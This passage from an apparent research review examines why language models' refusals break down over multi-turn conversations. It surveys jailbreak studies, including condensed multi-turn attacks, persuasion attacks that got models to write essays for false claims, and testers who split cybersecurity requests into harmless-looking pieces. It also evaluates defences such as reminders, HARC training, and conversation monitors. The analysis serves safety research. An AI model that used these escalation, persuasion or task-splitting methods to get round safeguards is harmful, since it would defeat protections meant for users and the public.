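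Jordan's experiments had the same problem in reverse, since a single harmless question made all nine models less willing to give an opinion. Researchers therefore need two baselines, an empty context and neutral text of the same length as the pressure. Comparing the neutral text with the empty context shows the effect of having a history, and comparing the pressure with the neutral text shows what the pressure adds. Li and colleagues' first experiment compares escalation only with an empty context and the persistence condition, which contains many refusals.

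### The whole conversation in one message

Putting an entire conversation into one message keeps most of its content but removes the back-and-forth. The resource account predicts that the model will refuse again, while the reinterpretation account predicts little change.

*M2S* (2025) condensed multi-turn jailbreaks into single messages and tested them on models that are now old. The condensed messages succeeded about as often as the conversations, and on many models more often. The researchers point out that this contradicts the intuition that a step-by-step conversation works by giving a model more chances to make a mistake. Bullwinkel's team had seen much the same with five conversations on Llama 3.

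Turns may still matter in some cases despite this result. *M2S* started with conversations that people had already developed into successful attacks, probably by watching how a model responded and adjusting their messages. Conversation may be a good way to find an effective sequence of messages, even if the sequence also works when combined into one message. The conversion also changes the format, and an unusual format can weaken refusal by itself. This could have offset a loss in effectiveness from removing the turns.

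Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion, though the effects vary by model. *DailySafe* (2026) tests whether models notice everyday hazards in conversations that include pictures. When the researchers put all the user's messages and pictures into one request, in their original order, average scores on two safety measures fell by 1.21 and 2.07 percentage points across 16 models. On the first measure, seven models improved and nine got worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 6.5 points and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 9.4.

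On average, the models were slightly safer over several turns than with a single request. A general loss of caution during the conversation would have made most of them less safe. However, nobody was pressing these models to misbehave, and a conversation gave them several chances to warn the user instead of one. Those extra chances might hide some loss of caution in the later turns.

*DailySafe* also kept the final request fixed and changed what had come before. All four models in this test were more likely to advise the user to go ahead when the earlier risk had been cleared. Models should respond to context this way, because a request that was dangerous an hour ago may be safe now. But a misleading history can make a model respond the same way when the risk remains. The history can mislead without containing an outright lie, as *BayesBench* found when users told their own side of a dispute.

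### Why some refusals hold and others fail

Refusals fail much more easily on some topics than on others. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) asked three models from spring 2026 to write persuasive essays for six false or discredited claims. Each model also played the attacker, against the other two and against a copy of itself. The attacker had five turns to obtain the essay, with general instructions to bring new arguments and change the framing if the other model refused. The researchers ran ten conversations for each combination of attacker, target and claim, 540 in all, and counted a conversation as a failure if any of the five replies contained the essay.

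Qwen3.5-397B, acting as attacker, never asked for Holocaust denial in its first message, and asked for the essay on race and intelligence in only 13 of 30 conversations. If the attacker hasn't made the request, a refusal can't show whether the model under test would refuse it. The table therefore leaves out Qwen's conversations as attacker and counts the essays written in the other two attackers' conversations, out of 20 for each model and topic.

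| Topic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3.5-397B | Grok 4.20 | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creationism | 20 | 11 | 3 | 34 |
| Flat earth | 14 | 11 | 5 | 30 |
| Climate denial | 14 | 4 | 1 | 19 |
| Vaccines are unsafe | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Innate racial differences in intelligence | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Holocaust denial | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opus gave in every time on creationism and never on Holocaust denial, with the same attackers and the same number of turns, so the amount of conversation evidently didn't determine the outcome. The Opus attacker declined to ask for Holocaust denial about one time in six, so the last row slightly overstates how well Opus resisted. The only Holocaust-denial essay in all 540 conversations came from Grok with Qwen as the attacker. Oddly, Qwen had not asked for one at the start.

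These differences are compatible with the resource account. A general capacity should run low on every topic, but the simple rule h × R > θ allows requests to differ in how harmful they seem. With the invented numbers used earlier, a request with h = 0.6 succeeds on the third try, while one with h = 1 fails five times and succeeds on the sixth. A five-turn experiment would then find that the model always gives in on one topic and never on the other, even though the same resource is running down in both.

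The timing is harder for the resource account to explain. Across all 540 conversations, 6% had produced an essay by the first turn, 22% by the second and 26% by the third, and the last two turns together added about two percentage points. By these totals, a conversation still without an essay had about a 17% chance of producing one at turn 2, 5% at turn 3 and between 1% and 2% at each of the last two turns. If refusing used up a limited resource, the later turns should have had the highest chance. As before, a mixture of easy and hard topics could hide a modest rise, but on Holocaust denial, where the models had refused the most times, the rate stayed near zero throughout.

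Nogueira and colleagues expect that ten or more turns would change little on the hardest topics. They are probably right, although they tested only five turns. A better test of specificity would be to switch topics at the end. After Opus has refused several times and then written the creationism essay, the attacker could ask for Holocaust denial. Researchers could then compare the answer with the one Opus gives when a conversation starts with that request.

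Some of the essays were also not clear cases of giving in. Opus wrote an essay in its first reply in 17% of its conversations, before the attacker had applied any sustained pressure. On climate denial, it repeatedly insisted on including a note that the essay was one-sided, but the judge still counted these essays as failures. A stricter definition of failure would lower the failure rates for the easier topics more than for the hardest ones, where the models mostly refused outright. Willingness to argue for a false claim also may not predict willingness to help with an attack.

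Not every model reliably refuses the hardest topics. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from an earlier generation, wrote the essays in 78% to 95% of conversations on average, depending on the attacker, and reliably refused none of the topics. Qwen3.5-4B is even smaller but much newer, and the strongest attacker got essays from it only 48% of the time. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that the generation of training matters more than size. Newer training seems to have made models refuse very firmly on a few topics while leaving them easy to persuade on others, so a model's resistance on one topic doesn't reliably predict its resistance on another.

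## What successful remedies reveal about the cause

Developers have found several ways to keep models refusing through a long conversation. But a remedy can work without undoing the cause, so its success does not necessarily show why refusals fail. A stronger reminder to refuse, for example, could help whether repeated requests had worn the model down or the conversation had reframed the request.

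If the model refuses when h × R > θ, with θ at 0.5, halving either the stock R or the estimated harm h can lower a request's score from 0.9 to 0.45, so the model complies. A defence that multiplies every score by 1.5 raises it to 0.675 in either case, and the model refuses, so we can't tell from this success which of the two had fallen. The defence also raises a harmless request's score from 0.35 to 0.525, which makes the model refuse it. Any test of a defence therefore has to count needless refusals too.

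### Reminders of the rules

If repeating the rules partway through a conversation restores refusal, there are at least three possible reasons. The rules are now near the end of the context, where they may receive more attention, as the dilution account predicts. The reminder is also new evidence about what kind of conversation this is, so it could change how the model interprets the request. In the simple resource account, a reminder doesn't replenish the resource that refusing uses up, but a defender of the account could say that it does.

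The early work on reminders was about ordinary instructions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as one telling it to reply in French. Over eight exchanges, Llama 2 70B gradually followed its own prompt less and its partner's more. Dilution can explain why it followed its own prompt less, but not why it followed its partner's more, which looks more like copying.

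The researchers also tracked the share of attention that one part of a smaller Llama 2 model gave to the system prompt. This share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. If every new token diluted the prompt equally, the share would have fallen during replies as well.

One remedy they tried was to repeat the system prompt before the user's messages. Another changed the attention directly. If the system prompt had a share π of the attention, they raised it to

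π′ = π^k, with k between 0 and 1

With k = 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Both remedies made the model follow its instructions better but lowered its score on a general knowledge test. When they lowered that score by similar amounts, repetition worked better late in the conversation and the attention change worked better early.

The attention change is the more informative remedy because it adds no text and so can't supply new evidence. But it still strengthens a signal that was already there, like the sharpening that helped safety classifiers with long documents. Extra attention would increase the system prompt's influence even if the model had drifted by copying its partner. Neither remedy was tested on harmful requests, so we don't know how many needless refusals they would cause.

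In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift levels off. They had three older models play customers with fixed goals, and measured how much each model's next-token probabilities differed from GPT-4.1's. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average difference by 6% to 12%, and another model's ratings of the replies rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

To estimate where drift settles, they fitted

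D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b·D_t

where D_t is the difference at turn t. The change is zero when D is −a/b. For Llama 3.1 70B, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, which gives a level of about 14.8. Dongre and colleagues treat the negative b as a force that pulls the model back towards its goal. However, b would also be about −1 if D merely bounced around a fixed average and no turn affected the next. Either reading counts against a steady loss, since a resource that ran down would carry its losses forward.

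Dongre and colleagues write that reminders consistently lowered the settling level, but their estimate of that level for Llama 3.1 70B rose to 15.7. The study didn't test refusal either. In its other task, the models had to keep to a formal style while the user asked for a chattier one, and a model that gives way there may just be doing what the user wants.

### A system prompt as a standing reminder

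The best figures for a recent model come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports tests of the model both without a system prompt and with the one from Anthropic's consumer product. In the multi-turn tests, another Claude model played the user, with a persona, aims and tactics specified by Anthropic's policy experts. The results are given in per cent and date from September, two months before Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor.

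| Test | No system prompt | Consumer system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests: harmless reply | 94.67 | 99.53 |
| Self-harm conversations: appropriate throughout | 60 | 94 |
| Child safety conversations: appropriate throughout | 84 | 100 |
| Election conversations: appropriate throughout | 90 | 88 |
| Single harmless requests: refused | 0 | 0.34 |

The prompt cut failures by about 91% on single harmful requests, where no earlier conversation could have worn the model down, and by 85% in the self-harm conversations. It therefore seems to make the model more cautious in general, so the 85% reduction doesn't show that the prompt reversed an effect of the conversation. The prompt increased needless refusals only slightly.

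The election result is harder to explain if the prompt restored a general capacity to refuse. In that case, the prompt should have helped with elections too, and a similar cut in failures would have raised the score to about 98%. Instead, the score hardly changed, and 98% is outside its six-point margin of error. More likely, the prompt helps where its content fits the problem. Anthropic had added wording about self-harm after its reviewers found weaknesses there, and it had used prompt updates in the same way for the previous model, Fable 5.

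Some failures need a different remedy. In one election conversation, a user kept reframing a request for a list of supporters with made-up identities. The model declined every time, but in doing so it described how to build such a list. Strengthening refusal wouldn't help much there, because the model was already refusing.

### Tying refusal to recognition of harm

HARC, the training method that Chua and colleagues published in July 2026, is meant to make a model refuse whenever it recognises harm. This should work if the resource account is right, because a worn-down model still recognises the harm. Under the reinterpretation account, the model may not recognise the harm, and then HARC would not make it refuse.

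The method trains a small set of added weights. For each harmful request, it applies the penalty

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosines between the model's hidden states and the harmfulness and refusal directions, and m is 0.5. If p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, all of it for the weak refusal signal. For harmless requests, the method penalises any positive value of either cosine. It does the same for the first 32 tokens of the reply, because a model may recognise harm only once it has started writing. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to leave its answers to harmless ones unchanged.

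Chua and colleagues tested four kinds of attack. Their judge scored each reply from 1 to 5, and they rescaled the average to 0–100%, so the harm scores below measure severity rather than the usual attack success rates. They counted needless refusals on two public test sets, XSTest and CoCoNot. Each cell gives the percentage before and after HARC.

| Model | Harm score | Needless refusals, XSTest | Needless refusals, CoCoNot |
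|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 → 9.2 | 10.9 → 3.5 | 7.4 → 8.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.2 → 13.3 | 9.1 → 2.6 | 9.4 → 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.8 → 6.4 | 4.8 → 6.5 | 2.0 → 7.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 52.3 → 14.8 | 0.4 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 14.8 |

This is an impressive result on the two small models. Ordinary training on the same data lowered Llama 8B's harm score to 15.7%, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. HARC had worse side effects on the larger models. Qwen 72B's rate of needless refusals on CoCoNot rose more than fivefold, although Chua and colleagues describe needless refusals on the larger models as close to the original level.

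Tying the two signals together accounts for only part of the benefit. In a comparison on three of the attacks, the two ordinary training terms alone reduced Llama 8B's harm score from 49.2% to 23.3%, and adding the penalties on the two signals reduced it to 12.0%. The ordinary terms produced about 70% of the improvement on Llama 8B and about half on Qwen 7B.

The results for individual attacks show why a remedy's success is hard to interpret. Attacks that reworded the request had lowered the harmfulness signal in Llama 8B, which fits the reinterpretation account. HARC cut the harm score for these attacks from 47% to 6%, even though it should have worked poorly against them. One reason may be that the penalty raises the harmfulness signal as well as the refusal signal, so HARC can also correct a misreading of the request.

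HARC's weakest result, on Llama 8B, is more informative. Attacks that disguised the request as a programming task had lowered both signals, and HARC reduced their harm score only from 35% to 29%. We would expect this if the model had not recognised the harm. But HARC reduced the score much more on Llama 70B, from 69% to 24%, so this pattern may not hold for every model.

Chua and colleagues want to defend against multi-turn dialogue, among other threats, but none of the four attacks they tested was an escalating conversation. A defence that works on single prompts may not work on conversations, as the circuit-breaker defence showed. If HARC failed on escalating conversations and the harmfulness signal was also missing there, the reinterpretation account would gain some support. If it worked, either account could be right.

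### Training and monitoring on whole conversations

Most training against multi-turn attacks rewards safe replies, according to *ShallowDefend* (2026). Developers show the model good replies to imitate or have another model grade its replies for harm. This training could help whatever causes the model to stop refusing, because it changes the model's replies directly.

*ShallowDefend* adds a step in which the model assesses the conversation and commits to a decision. When the researchers kept the assessment but removed the commitment, little of the protection remained. If the model's only problem were misreading the request, the assessment alone should have helped more, provided the model reached the right conclusion. The result fits better with a model that can recognise harm and still fail to act on it. But the test replayed scripted attacks, so the attacker couldn't adapt to what the model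 said.

OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations gives some support to the other explanation. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use earlier messages and introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that carry signs of serious risk from one conversation into later ones. With these changes, safe replies across conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates.

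A new conversation contains no earlier refusals and little text, so neither wearing down nor dilution explains why the model had been missing these risks. It lacked information that would have changed how it interpreted the request. But OpenAI also trained the model to use the summaries, so we can't tell how much the summaries alone helped. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, but OpenAI gave no figure for needless refusals.

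Developers can also use a separate model to monitor the conversation. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes monitors trained on 98,626 conversations, about half of them attacks. The safe half includes conversations that run long or grow steadily more complex, so the monitor doesn't learn to treat those features as signs of an attack. Some of the attacks start on a harmless topic and turn harmful over 6 to 34 turns.

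If a monitor catches an attack that the chat model complied with, the text must have contained evidence of harm. The chat model may have failed to detect that evidence, or detected it and complied anyway. A good monitor is useful under either account, so its success does little to show which is correct.

### Remedies that would separate the accounts

A remedy that should work on one account and fail on another would be more useful. For example, after a model has started to comply, researchers could add a sentence stating the real purpose of the request, without mentioning rules or refusal, and then ask again. On the reinterpretation account, this might raise h from 0.4 back to 0.9, and the model would refuse. On the simple resource account, a model whose stock has fallen to 0.5 would still comply, however harmful the request now looks.

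The test needs a control that puts a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place. Without it, the interruption alone could explain a return to refusal. A third version with a plain reminder of the rules would show whether stating the purpose has any effect that a reminder doesn't.

Researchers could also start a new conversation with a neutral summary of the old one. The summary would keep the user's claimed purpose, leave out the refusals, and not comment on whether the request is harmful. Any limited stock of resistance would then be full, there would be little text to cause dilution, and the model would have no earlier replies to stay consistent with. The depletion, dilution and consistency explanations therefore predict that the model will refuse again, while the reinterpretation account predicts that it will still comply. If the summary left out the claimed purpose, every account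 would predict refusal, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

None of the defences described above used either remedy in this form, though some work comes close. OpenAI's safety summaries allow a fresh start, but they deliberately include warnings, so they are not neutral. The experiments that put a whole conversation into one message are closer in some ways. They used older models, and the attacks mostly still worked, as the reinterpretation account predicts. But the combined messages kept much more of the original content than a short summary would.

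The nearest evidence on stating the purpose as a remedy comes from outside testers who spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic reports that in ten sessions the testers got help by splitting a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall aim. This suggests that hiding the purpose mattered, but the safeguards include separate classifiers, so the blocks don't show what the model itself would have done.

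Even an ordinary reminder would be more informative if researchers measured the same request's projection onto the harmfulness direction before and after it. If refusal returned while the projection stayed the same, the reminder probably didn't work by changing the model's representation of how harmful the request was. If both rose, reinterpretation would be the better explanation, as long as the direction still tracked harmfulness at that point in the conversation.
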